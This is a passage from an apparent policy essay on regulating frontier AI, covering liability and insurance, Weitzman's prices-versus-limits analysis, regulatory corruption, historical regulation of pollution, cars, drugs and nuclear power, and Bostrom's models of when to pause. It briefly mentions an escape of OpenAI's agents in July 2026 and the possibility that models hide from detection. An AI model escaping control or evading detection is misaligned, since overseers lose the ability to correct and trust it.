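Insurers could help, but Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, so their main problem is more the race for market share than a lack of assets. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured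 against an AI catastrophe.

Trout recommends compulsory insurance limited to catastrophic risks, ideally from a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Competing insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes instead of reducing risk. A mutual would give developers a shared interest in each other's safety. The proposal in Oxford Law Blogs would also give frontier developers a reason to watch each other, by making them jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could pay. But no insurance pool can pay for human extinction, and Trout hopes only that precautions against smaller disasters would also make extinction less likely.

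Strict liability may not always help potential victims either. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it could greatly raise what they pay to insure against injury, and that they are worse off if the extra safety is worth less to them than the increase.

Liability does not cover some risks at all. If one developer's release leads a rival to rush, and the rival's model then causes a disaster, no court is likely to hold the first developer liable. Weil accepts that other policies would have to deal with such races.

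Shavell's results therefore support liability as a complement to regulation more than as a substitute for it. Lawsuits and insurance can make large companies careful about harms of up to perhaps tens of billions of dollars. For larger harms, the incentive weakens and a binding limit matters more. Liability and regulation would work badly together if meeting the standard excused a company from lawsuits, as certification partly would under Ball's proposal. Companies would then have less reason to exceed the standard, and giving them that reason is the main advantage of using both.

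### Weitzman: a price or a limit

A government could also charge companies for risk before any harm occurs. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure AI developers and charge them compulsory fees based on experts' estimates of the risk. Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk could work, because it is much harder to measure how much a laboratory's actions add to the danger than how much carbon dioxide a power plant emits.

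Even if officials could set a fee, a fixed limit might be better. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when each is preferable. With perfect information both give the same result, because for every limit there is a price that leads companies to choose it. The difference appears when the regulator is unsure what precautions cost. Under a price, companies adjust how careful they are to their actual costs. Under a limit, they do what the rule says, whatever it costs. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a limit is:

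Δ ≈ σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

C″ is how quickly the cost of one more unit of caution rises as companies become more careful. B″ is how quickly the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each extra unit helps less than the one before. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. The limit is better when Δ is negative, which happens when the benefit of one more unit falls faster than its cost rises, that is, when the damage climbs steeply as caution falls short.

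Suppose caution means months of testing, and each month costs $1 billion more than the one before. The regulator's estimate of these monthly costs is typically wrong by $2 billion. A developer whose monthly costs are $2 billion higher than expected will respond to a price by testing for two fewer months than the regulator wanted. If the benefit of each extra month of testing falls by $3 billion a month, Δ is 4 × (−3 + 1) / 2, or −4, so a fixed testing period is better by $4 billion. If the benefit falls by only $0.5 billion a month, the price is better by $1 billion.

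Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. The government could announce a price for flights and see how many airlines respond, but too few aircraft would mean disaster. Ordering airlines to send them would cost more than necessary but would be safer.

Whether a limit or a fee is better for AI depends on how danger grows with capability. If models become uncontrollable beyond some point, as Yudkowsky fears, a limit is better because a small shortfall in caution could be catastrophic. If every increase in capability adds about the same risk, a fee is better, provided officials can measure the risk.

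Two refinements of the model also favour limits for frontier AI. Prices work best with many independent companies, because the companies with low costs then take most of the precautions, but there are few frontier developers. Limits also become more attractive when precautions tend to be most valuable when they are most expensive. This is probably true of AI, since the models whose delay would lose the most revenue are often the most capable and therefore the most dangerous.

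The formula is an approximation that holds when errors about cost are small and caution is near its best level, but errors about AI may be huge. It also applies only if the regulator limits the right thing. A cap on training compute limits danger only while compute and danger rise together, and that link has weakened.

### Acemoglu and Verdier: inspectors who take bribes

Shavell and Weitzman assume that officials carry out the policy honestly. Acemoglu and Verdier (2000) drop that assumption in *The Choice between Market Failures and Corruption*. In their model, people run businesses or work as government inspectors. A business can use a good technology, which costs its owner more but benefits everybody else, or a bad one. Without a government, every business chooses the bad one. The government can tax the bad technology and subsidise the good one, but it has to hire inspectors to find out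 which one each business uses, and an inspector can lie in return for a bribe.

The government pays inspectors more than they could earn elsewhere so that they have something to lose if caught taking bribes. This makes intervention more expensive. Suppose each business produces 4 units of output and the good technology costs 1 unit. If no inspector would take a bribe, intervention is worthwhile when each use of the good technology gives the public more than 3 units of benefit. If inspectors could demand everything at stake as a bribe, and the government caught one corrupt inspector in three, the benefit would have to exceed 4. Some interventions are therefore not worthwhile when officials are corruptible, but those that correct a large enough market failure still are.

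Acemoglu and Verdier then assume that some inspectors are harder to catch than others. To keep even these inspectors honest, the government would have to pay every inspector a very high wage. If only a few are hard to catch, the government may do better to pay less and accept that those few will take bribes. Some corruption in an agency therefore doesn't prove that the public would be better off without the agency.

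The result holds only if corruption is rare, the market failure is large, and the people who design the policy want to benefit the public. If every inspector takes bribes, businesses get the same treatment whichever technology they use, so the intervention is pure waste.

These conditions would be hard to meet in AI regulation. In the economic model, a government can reduce bribery by hiring many inspectors and imposing small penalties, so that each inspector can collect only small bribes. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, and avoiding a block on one AI system might be worth $20 billion to a company, far more than any official's salary. The economic model also omits the harm from false reassurance. In it, bribing an inspector doesn't make people less careful, but a corrupt safety certificate might persuade hospitals or banks to rely on a dangerous AI system.

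### Djankov and colleagues: private harm and state abuse

In that model, the government's leaders are benevolent even if its inspectors are not. Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003), in *The new comparative economics*, start from the fear that the state itself may be dangerous. They call harm that private parties do to each other "disorder" and harm by the state and its agents "dictatorship". Dictatorship in this sense includes officials helping established companies keep out competitors, so it covers regulatory capture as well as tyranny.

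They describe four ways to control business, in order of increasing state power: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. More state power usually reduces disorder and increases dictatorship. The best choice has the lowest combined loss from the two. The invented figures below show how that choice can depend on the country.

| Strategy | Loss from private harm | Loss from state abuse, strong checks | Total | Loss from state abuse, weak checks | Total |
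|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market discipline | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Lawsuits | 40 | 5 | 45 | 10 | 50 |
| Regulation | 20 | 15 | 35 | 40 | 60 |
| State ownership | 10 | 45 | 55 | 90 | 100 |

A country with strong courts and a free press should regulate, while one whose officials face few checks should rely on lawsuits. The same AI law could therefore be justified in one country and harmful in another.

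Djankov and colleagues think the case for regulation is strongest when the parties are very unequal, because a rich defendant can hire better lawyers, delay the case or influence the judge. A person harmed by a large AI company's model would face such a defendant. They also recommend considering a middle option between lawsuits and regulation, in which the state writes a specific rule and private parties enforce it in court. If a law required developers to publish certain test results, a judge would only have to decide whether a company had published them, not whether its model was safe.

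They expect capture to increase as the state gains power, because a more powerful agency is more valuable to control. In their view this doesn't show that regulation has failed, since the total loss may still be lower. Their framework is useful for organising the question but less so for answering it, because it requires measuring both kinds of loss on the same scale, and people disagree about how to weigh a small chance of extinction against a small chance of lasting tyranny. Only evidence about particular countries and industries can fill in the table.

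### Irreversible harm, rival states and growing errors

All four models mostly treat policy as a single decision, with no chance to learn and choose again. This matters when a harm is irreversible. Suppose a company wants to let anyone download an AI model. The release would be worth $100 billion if the model is safe and cost $150 billion if it is dangerous. There is a 30% chance that it is dangerous, so releasing it now has an expected value of $25 billion. If the government delays the release by a year, a safe model is worth $10 billion less, but officials may learn whether it is safe. If they are certain to find out, waiting is worth $63 billion, because they would allow only a safe release. If they learn nothing and allow it anyway, waiting is worth only $18 billion.

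A government must also consider what other governments will do. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, extends the earlier analysis to jurisdictions whose pollution affects one another. When their uncertainties are independent, each should still use the original formula to choose between a price and a limit. But the formula does not address whether rivals will respond by relaxing their own rules. If a strict national rule lowered the risk from domestic AI by 0.4 percentage points but led another country to take on 0.5 points of extra risk, the world would be worse off. Liability has the same weakness. Weil suggests a treaty for countries such as the United States and China to enforce each other's court judgments, but he doubts that it is feasible.

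The models also mostly leave out regulators whose mistakes grow with their power. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows equally little whether its standard is strict or lax, and only Djankov and colleagues make abuse increase with the power of the state. Suppose each step up in an agency's power prevents 10 units of harm, but the harm from its errors equals the square of the number of steps. With five steps, the agency prevents 50 units and causes 25, for a net benefit of 25, the most it can achieve. With ten steps, it prevents 100 and causes 100, so the public gains nothing, and with twelve, the public would be better off without a regulator.

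## What flawed regulators achieved with earlier technologies

Economic models can show when a regulator's mistakes would outweigh its benefits, but not how often this happens. Researchers have tried to measure that for technologies that governments have regulated for decades. The regulation of air pollution, cars, medicines and nuclear power is a good test of the claim that poor regulation can be better than none, because critics attacked the detailed rules in all four cases. Every estimate depends partly on a guess about what would have happened without the rules.

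### Air pollution

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common air pollutants to levels that protected public health. The courts have ruled that the agency may not consider cost when it sets these limits. *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2018) describes some of the Act's perverse effects. Because its strict requirements applied only to new cars and industrial plants, owners had a reason to keep old, dirty ones running. In 1977 Congress made new coal-fired power plants remove sulphur from their exhaust gases, so switching to low-sulphur coal was no longer enough. This was a political victory for eastern US mines, which sold high-sulphur coal.

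The EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990* (1997) compared the actual country with a modelled one in which pollution rules stayed as they were in 1970. It estimated that under the 1970 rules, another 205,000 Americans would have died early by 1990. Based on how much people would have paid to avoid the extra pollution, illness and deaths, the EPA valued the Act's benefits over the two decades at $22.2 trillion, within a range of $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion. The direct costs were $523 billion, so the central estimate of the benefits was about 42 times the costs.

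The study's main weakness is its model of the country without the Act. In *Clearing the Air*, Crandall, Rueter and Steger (1996) criticised a draft of the study for assuming that pollution would have got worse without the Act. Between 1950 and 1970, power plants' emissions of soot and dust per unit of electricity fell by 6% a year. The draft assumed that without the Act they would have risen by 1% a year after 1970. If the earlier fall had continued without the Act, these emissions would have been nearly 75% lower in 1990 than the draft assumed.

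Suppose we set the draft's estimate of power plants' soot and dust emissions without the Act at 100 units. Actual emissions were about 7, so the draft's estimate implies that the Act removed 93 units. If emissions had followed the critics' trend, they would have been about 25 without the Act, which would then have removed only 18 units, about a fifth as much. But if all of the Act's benefits shrank in the same proportion, they would still be worth about $4.3 trillion, or eight times the costs.

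According to Freeman (2002), in *Environmental Policy Since Earth Day I*, three-quarters of the estimated benefits came from preventing early deaths due to fine particles. The EPA valued each of these deaths at $6.3 million, based mostly on the extra pay that workers aged about 40 get for dangerous jobs, although most of the people at risk were much older. Lutter and Belzer (2000), in *EPA Pats Itself on the Back*, found the total benefits implausible because they roughly equalled the net worth of all American households in 1990. Freeman, who had served on the panel that reviewed the study, replied that the total equalled about 20% of Americans' personal income over the period, and he thought people might well have paid that much to avoid such an increase in pollution. Lutter and Belzer want Congress to get such reviews from bodies independent of the agency that runs the programme.

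More recent studies compare places or companies that faced strict rules with similar ones that did not. *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than three dozen studies of federal air quality rules. One found that a programme for trading permits to emit nitrogen oxides prevented about 2,000 deaths a year in 19 states. But Aldy and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably compare the Act's total benefits with its total costs. One of them, Richard Morgenstern, had defended the EPA's draft in the 1990s, calling its case compelling in *In Response to "Clearing the Air"*, which he wrote with Brenner.

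The Act very probably passed the outcome test, although the figure of 42 to 1 is unreliable. Even Crandall and colleagues accept that crude pollution controls can be worth far more than they cost when the pollution is bad enough. They object that a programme can look good on average even if some of its rules cost more than they are worth. In their invented example, the first controls cost $10 billion a year and bring $250 billion of benefits, while later ones cost another $140 billion and add only $50 billion. The programme's total benefits are twice its costs, but the government should have stopped much earlier.

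Freeman reports a study by the economist Robert Hahn of 35 final rules under the Clean Air Act, which together had estimated net benefits of about $660 billion. Almost two-thirds of this came from one rule that cut the lead in petrol, and only 19 of the rules clearly had net benefits. Freeman concludes that the emission limits for cars, apart from the removal of lead, cost more than they were worth. This may be too harsh, because he credits the benefits of fewer fine particles mainly to controls on factories and power plants, while Aldy and colleagues think lower nitrogen oxide emissions from cars probably explain part of the fall in particles in California.

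The EPA did worse with water. Under the Clean Water Act, Americans were willing to pay about $9.9 billion a year for cleaner rivers, while controlling water pollution cost about $59.7 billion. The $9.9 billion leaves out lakes, coasts and toxic chemicals, but the gap is large. For drinking water, the agency's limits on the ten carcinogens that were cheapest to control cost $2.9 million for each cancer death prevented, while its limits on more than 60 others cost $127 million for each death prevented. The EPA therefore produced some of the country's best environmental rules and some of its worst, often because Congress had told it to ignore costs or to regulate a long list of chemicals.

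A rule can also be worth having even if a better one is available. Grossman and Cole (1999) argue in *When is Command-and-Control Efficient?* that critics of the early Clean Air Act often confuse these two judgements. Economists usually prefer tradable permits to rules that tell every factory which equipment to install. But a permit system requires measuring each factory's emissions, which was hard in the 1970s. Under an equipment rule, an inspector could instead check whether the equipment was in place and working.

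The US acid rain programme shows that tradable emissions permits can work when plants have monitors. Brookings puts the programme's benefits at around 40 times its costs, which were about 83% lower than expected. Trading was only partly responsible for these results. Aldy and colleagues report that it reduced costs by about 20% compared with a uniform standard that would have cut emissions by the same amount.

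### Car safety

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman suspected that drivers who felt safer would take more risks. He used data from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, then compared the prediction with actual deaths. He was most confident that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). He found that fewer people died inside cars, but that additional deaths among people outside them offset the lives saved.

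Even if drivers do respond this way, they may not cancel out the whole benefit. Suppose 40,000 people in cars and 8,000 pedestrians die each year, and new equipment makes a crash 20% less likely to kill the people in the car. If drivers become less careful and have 10% more crashes, deaths in cars fall to 35,200 and pedestrian deaths rise to 8,800. The rules still save a net 4,000 lives a year. Crashes would have to rise by 20% to cancel out the gain.

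Most later researchers found that drivers offset only part of the safety gain. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers took somewhat more risks, but that the protection from the equipment far outweighed the added danger. Crandall later became a critic of the EPA, so a general sympathy for regulation is unlikely to explain this result. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. However, *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found that drivers' behaviour noticeably weakened the effect of the rules, though the estimates were imprecise.

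Many of these studies used national or state totals, which make it hard to separate the effect of safety rules from changes in income, drinking or the age of drivers. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) instead studied individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. Drivers may therefore offset much of the benefit of some devices by taking more risks, especially with antilock brakes, which they can feel working.

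The official estimate is far more favourable. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, calculates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for more than half of these, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). But the figure counts lives saved by the equipment, whether or not the rules were responsible. It includes people saved by lap belts in 1960, before federal standards existed, and carmakers would have fitted some of the later equipment voluntarily. Belts also saved far more people once most drivers wore them. Even if only a tenth of the total was due to the rules, they saved about 60,000 lives, so Peltzman's finding of no effect was probably wrong for the rules as a whole.

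### Medicines

Since 1938, companies have had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe. A 1962 law also made them show that it works. Brookings gives the usual argument for such rules, that manufacturers know much more about a drug than patients do and could hide its dangers.

The FDA's best-known success came before the 1962 law. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed a drug onto the market after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for more evidence, which restarted the 60 days. She worried about nerve damage, but doctors abroad soon discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

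Kelsey's review helped even though she did not know the drug's worst danger. It worked because patients in other countries were already taking the drug, and its effects came to light while she waited. Her case also shows the risk of automatic approval after a deadline, a rule that some AI bills would bring back. A less determined reviewer, or one with too many other applications, might have let the drug through.

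In a 1973 article, Peltzman argued that the 1962 law did far more harm by delaying drugs than good by keeping ineffective ones off the market. He used earlier trends to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and found that the actual number had fallen from about 40 a year to 16. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of dying patients who might accept dangerous side effects for a chance to live longer, but die before a drug is approved.

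The prediction is again the weak point. Fewer new drugs also appeared in Britain in the 1960s, so the American law probably did not cause the whole fall. Nobody can count the people who would have been harmed by drugs that companies abandoned because they expected the FDA to reject them.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) is a narrower study that avoids some of these problems. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and reach decisions sooner. Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000 years. This is good evidence that the FDA had been too slow and that more staff helped. It is weak evidence about whether patients would be better off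 with no approval system, because the FDA still reviewed every drug.

### Nuclear power

In the 1970s, American nuclear regulators applied some new safety requirements to plants that were already half built, so electricity companies had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. Critics blame these rules for making new plants unaffordable.

Regulation was only part of the reason nuclear plants became more expensive to build. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) uses five decades of data to divide the rise in costs among its causes. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses other than the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the building that surrounds the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only some of that increase. Regulation's exact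 share of the overall rise is hard to determine, since a plant may need more supervisors partly because the rules are complicated.

Closing nuclear plants or making them more expensive causes deaths if people burn coal instead. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its reactors. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The 2019 working paper estimated that each year the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people and the phase-out cost society about $12 billion in total. The version published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion.

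The closures saved lives overall only if the reactors would otherwise have killed an average of more than 1,100 people a year, for example through an accident every ten years that killed more than 11,000. The biggest uncertainty is how many accidents the closures prevented, because major accidents are too rare to measure. The estimate of pollution deaths also relies on health studies like those behind the EPA's figures.

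The German study is strong evidence against closing working reactors while coal plants still run. It is weaker evidence against American safety rules, since looser rules might have led to more accidents. Those rules probably still did net harm, because coal supplied much of the power that unbuilt reactors would have generated, but no study has measured this as directly as Jarvis and colleagues did for Germany. The rules could have been worthwhile if clean power had replaced the unbuilt reactors instead.

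### The broader record

These four cases are famous, so they may not be typical. In *Government Failure versus Market Failure* (2006), Clifford Winston, who also worked on the airbag study, surveyed economists' published estimates of what many more US federal policies against market failures had achieved. Most of the estimates came from the previous three decades. The policies dealt with monopoly, poor consumer information, pollution and public goods such as roads. Winston concluded that the government had often acted where there was no serious market failure, or had corrected one at needlessly high cost. In his view, government failure may cost the public considerably more than market failure does.

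The survey included only policies whose actual effects economists had studied. This makes the evidence better than a list of complaints, but it also affects which policies appear. Researchers may prefer to study rules they suspect are failing, and they can rarely measure how well a rule prevents a disaster that has not happened. Winston also judged many policies by how close they came to the most efficient result, which is a stricter standard than the outcome test.

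The survey is therefore a good reason to expect any new AI law to cost more than necessary, but a weaker reason to expect it to make a catastrophe more likely, since most of the failures in the survey wasted money or raised prices.

### What the better rules had in common

The best of these rules dealt with a harm that officials could measure. They could test both petrol and children's blood for lead. They could also check fairly easily whether a refinery had complied, and drivers could use unleaded petrol instead. Nuclear regulators could inspect a reactor just as thoroughly, but could not observe how much each new requirement reduced the chance of a meltdown.

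| Case | Measurable harm | Feedback on mistakes | Safer substitute | Enforceable target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | Yes | Within years | Yes | Yes |
| Car safety equipment | Yes | Within years | Yes | Yes, but not how people drive |
| New medicines | Partly, in trials | Good for harmful drugs, poor for delayed ones | Depends on the illness | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Not for rare accidents | Very little | Often not, where coal replaced it | Yes |
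| Catastrophic AI risk | No | Near misses only | Uncertain | Partly |

Four cases are too few to show that these features caused the successes. Governments may have succeeded with lead simply because it was so harmful. But rules that failed often lacked at least one of these features, and it is usually clear how the missing feature led to the failure.

Letting companies choose how to comply with a rule saves money only if every permitted option also reduces the harm. Petrol rules in some states set a bad target because they let refiners decide which smog-forming compounds to remove. Aldy and colleagues found that refiners removed butane, which was the cheapest to remove but contributes less to smog than other compounds, and ozone levels did not improve. Ozone levels did fall in California, where the rules specified the content of petrol in more detail.

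Governments can also set targets that nobody can meet. The US government required refiners to use large amounts of ethanol made from woody plants, but the technology was not commercially feasible. The EPA had to revise the requirement each year, which made the price of refiners' tradable credits unpredictable.

Feedback also depends on someone continuing to measure the harm. In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop estimating the dollar value of the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, although it would still calculate what the rules cost companies. The agency argued that its earlier figures had suggested too much certainty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026). That is a fair criticism of a single figure, but the agency could have dealt with it by reporting a wide range. The information still matters because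 the harm can be large. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that the air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power plants will cost the United States about $780 billion, in addition to the damage to the climate.

### How AI compares

Governments can count cyberattacks and fraud that involve AI and see whether a new rule reduces them, but they can't measure the chance of a catastrophe this way. The closest evidence comes from tests and from incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. This evidence is hard to interpret, because a fall in reported incidents could mean that models have become safer or that they avoid detection better.

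This makes AI more like nuclear accidents than air pollution, but it is not unusual for regulation to start with weak evidence. Freeman notes that Congress had no comprehensive estimate of benefits and costs when it considered the 1970 Clean Air Act. The EPA published its first one 27 years later, and experts still disputed the link between particles and early deaths long after the Act began to reduce particle pollution. CEI complains that proposals to regulate AI lack evidence that they would work. That lack of evidence is a good reason to start with rules that produce it, such as incident reports. But if Congress had demanded the same evidence about air pollution in 1970, the country would have missed most of the benefits.

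The main difference from AI is that regulators could mostly correct their mistakes with air pollution. If the EPA set a limit too high, more people became ill, researchers could study them, and the agency could tighten the limit. If regulators misjudged an AI model that could escape human control, there might be nobody able to correct the mistake. Gradual improvement in other industries is therefore weak support for waiting to see what goes wrong with AI.

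A new AI model often has a safer substitute, because people can keep using an older one while the company tests it. Blocking the new model would deprive them only of its improvements, whereas closing a German reactor meant replacing all of its electricity. However, some customers might switch to a similar model from a less careful developer, and the rule could then leave people less safe, as replacing nuclear power with coal did. A government should check what people would use instead before it assumes that a restriction makes them safer.

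Some AI rules can be enforced. Inspectors can check whether a developer has protected its models against theft, much as they once checked whether a factory had installed the right equipment. But no known method makes a model reliably do what people intend. If a law required developers to prove that a model could never escape their control, officials would have the same problem they had with ethanol. They would have to keep granting exceptions, or the law would become a ban. If legislators want a ban, they should write one and compare its costs and benefits openly.

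A performance target could fail for the same reason as the butane rule. If developers could choose which safety tests to pass, they would probably choose the cheapest, even if those tests missed the greatest dangers.

### Why both sides cite nuclear power

Critics of AI regulation cite nuclear power as a warning that governments can regulate a fairly safe technology so heavily that people turn to a more dangerous one. Supporters of stopping AI point out that ordinary regulation held back this valuable technology for decades without a police state. Both can be right, because regulation can slow a technology and still leave people less safe.

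Nuclear weapons complicate both arguments. The US agency that licenses civilian reactors has no authority over the weapons programme, and the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads while electricity companies struggled to get plants approved. Domestic regulation mainly restricted civilian use of the technology and left the more dangerous military use largely alone. An AI law could have a similar result if it applied to companies but exempted the armed forces. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this by excluding lawful federal activity.

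International treaties limited the testing and spread of nuclear weapons, and only nine countries have them today, far fewer than could have built them. This suggests that governments can restrain even a military technology, but that they need agreements with each other as well as rules for companies. It is unclear how much the treaties contributed, because many countries also relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection.

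The technology people compare AI to can decide their view of regulation before they look at any particular rule. People who think of AI as a reactor that could replace dirty power stations will mostly notice the harm from delay, while those who think of it as a bomb will mostly notice the danger of moving too fast. We can't use history to settle which view is right, because anyone who picks one of these comparisons has already assumed how dangerous AI is.

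Comparing individual rules is more useful. Requiring approval before an AI model is released, for example, resembles drug approval, and the FDA's experience suggests that an agency reviewing models would need enough staff to avoid long delays. But a dangerous AI model could harm people who never used it, whereas a harmful drug mainly injures the people who take it and their children.

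## Whether slowing AI down makes it safer

Frances Kelsey's delay kept thalidomide from American patients because doctors abroad discovered its harms while she waited, not because the drug became safer. A slowdown in AI would likewise help only if people used the extra time well, or if new evidence arrived before a dangerous model did. This matters most for badly drafted laws that hold up developers. Such laws may still be useful if delay lowers the risk by itself, but otherwise the main argument for slowing AI down with paperwork fails.

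### What could happen during a delay

Safety researchers could use the time gained from a slowdown to learn how to control more capable models. This works only if their research advances faster than AI capabilities do. A rule that only postpones releases does little to help, because a company can keep training stronger models while it waits for approval. A limit on training gives researchers longer to study each generation of models before the next one arrives.

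Governments could also use the time gained from a slowdown. If the danger comes as soon as Amodei fears, the FRONTIER Act's verifiers will start work too late unless something slows AI down.

A slower pace would also leave more time to react to warning signs, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. But incidents like this happen when people test or use new models, so a rule that kept those models out of use would delay some of the warnings.

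### How a delay could backfire

Slowing down careful developers may let careless ones get ahead. Suppose two developers are competing to build the first superintelligence. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful one wins and 15% if the careless one does. The careful developer has an 80% chance of winning, so the overall risk is 7%. A new law then makes developers spend another year on safety, but only the careful one obeys. This lowers the risk from its model to 3%. If its chance of winning falls to 60%, the overall risk rises to 7.8%, but if it falls only to 75%, the overall risk drops to 6%. The law lowers the overall risk as long as the careful developer keeps more than a two-thirds chance of winning.

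The careless developer could be evading the law in the same country or working in another country that has no such law. Frontier developers can't easily move abroad, because they need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Their researchers can move more easily, and a company can rent computing power in another country without moving anyone.

Progress may also accumulate during a pause. If a government stopped large training runs for three years while the supply of chips doubled every year, a developer could use eight times as many chips when the pause ended. Better training methods could multiply the effect. Models might then improve in one jump, without anyone having experience with the versions in between. This is a good argument against pausing training while chip production continues, but a much weaker one against limiting the chips themselves.

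*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. An exemption for national security could move AI work into military projects, which are more secretive and more focused on weapons. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept one later. A short pause could become permanent if the people in charge preferred to wait a little longer each time it was due to end. Bostrom finds many of these outcomes plausible but does not estimate how likely any of them is.

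He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the dangerous system, because they could then test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. If so, a year of delay now would improve safety less than a year of delay just before the release of the first superintelligence.

### What people lose by waiting

AI might eventually cure most diseases and slow ageing, in which case more people would die if it were delayed. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

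His simplest model counts only people who are alive now. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if it succeeded, because medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97% would be acceptable. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

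Few people have to choose between building superintelligence immediately and never building it, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to lower the risk, but some people die in the meantime. His formula for the best delay, in years, is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk, and r is the rate at which safety research lowers it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ after a success. If the formula gives a negative number, there is no reason to wait.

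| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. In the model, each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Those who die lose a long life only if superintelligence would have succeeded, which is 80% likely, so the loss is also about 2 points. The gain and the loss are almost equal, and the best delay is only eight months.

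Bostrom's 2.5% annual chance of dying is too high for short delays. He uses it because, if held constant, it gives an average of 40 more years of life. The actual rate is less than 0.8% (62 million deaths a year among roughly 8 billion people), because most people die old. At that rate, the best delay in the eight-month case would be about eleven years. Today's population would age during that wait and its death rate would rise, so the best delay would be shorter, but probably still several years.

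The results also change if people care less about benefits in the distant future. If they discount future benefits by 3% a year, a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year justifies a wait of 29 years instead of none. If ordinary medical research found a way to slow ageing, people could wait much longer for superintelligence without dying first.

Leaving out future generations matters even more, because extinction would prevent them from existing. Bostrom notes that his earlier paper found even very long delays can be worthwhile from their perspective. But delay can prolong other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity, such as engineered pandemics. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk of extinction only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others.

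Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a twentieth of what remains each year, while other dangers that superintelligence would remove add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year. Waiting for the first year lowers the AI risk by 0.5 points and adds only 0.1 points of other risk. The yearly drop in AI risk then shrinks, and after about 30 years it would only equal the risk added by waiting. Someone who thinks the other dangers are five times as large would not wait at all.

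### When to pause

Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from the time between its creation and its widespread use. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Once researchers have the system, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%.

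Under the same model, developers who could choose when AGI arrives should often build it sooner, so that the fast safety research could begin. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, a power to hold back a finished AI system, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, is far more useful than paperwork that slows every project years in advance.

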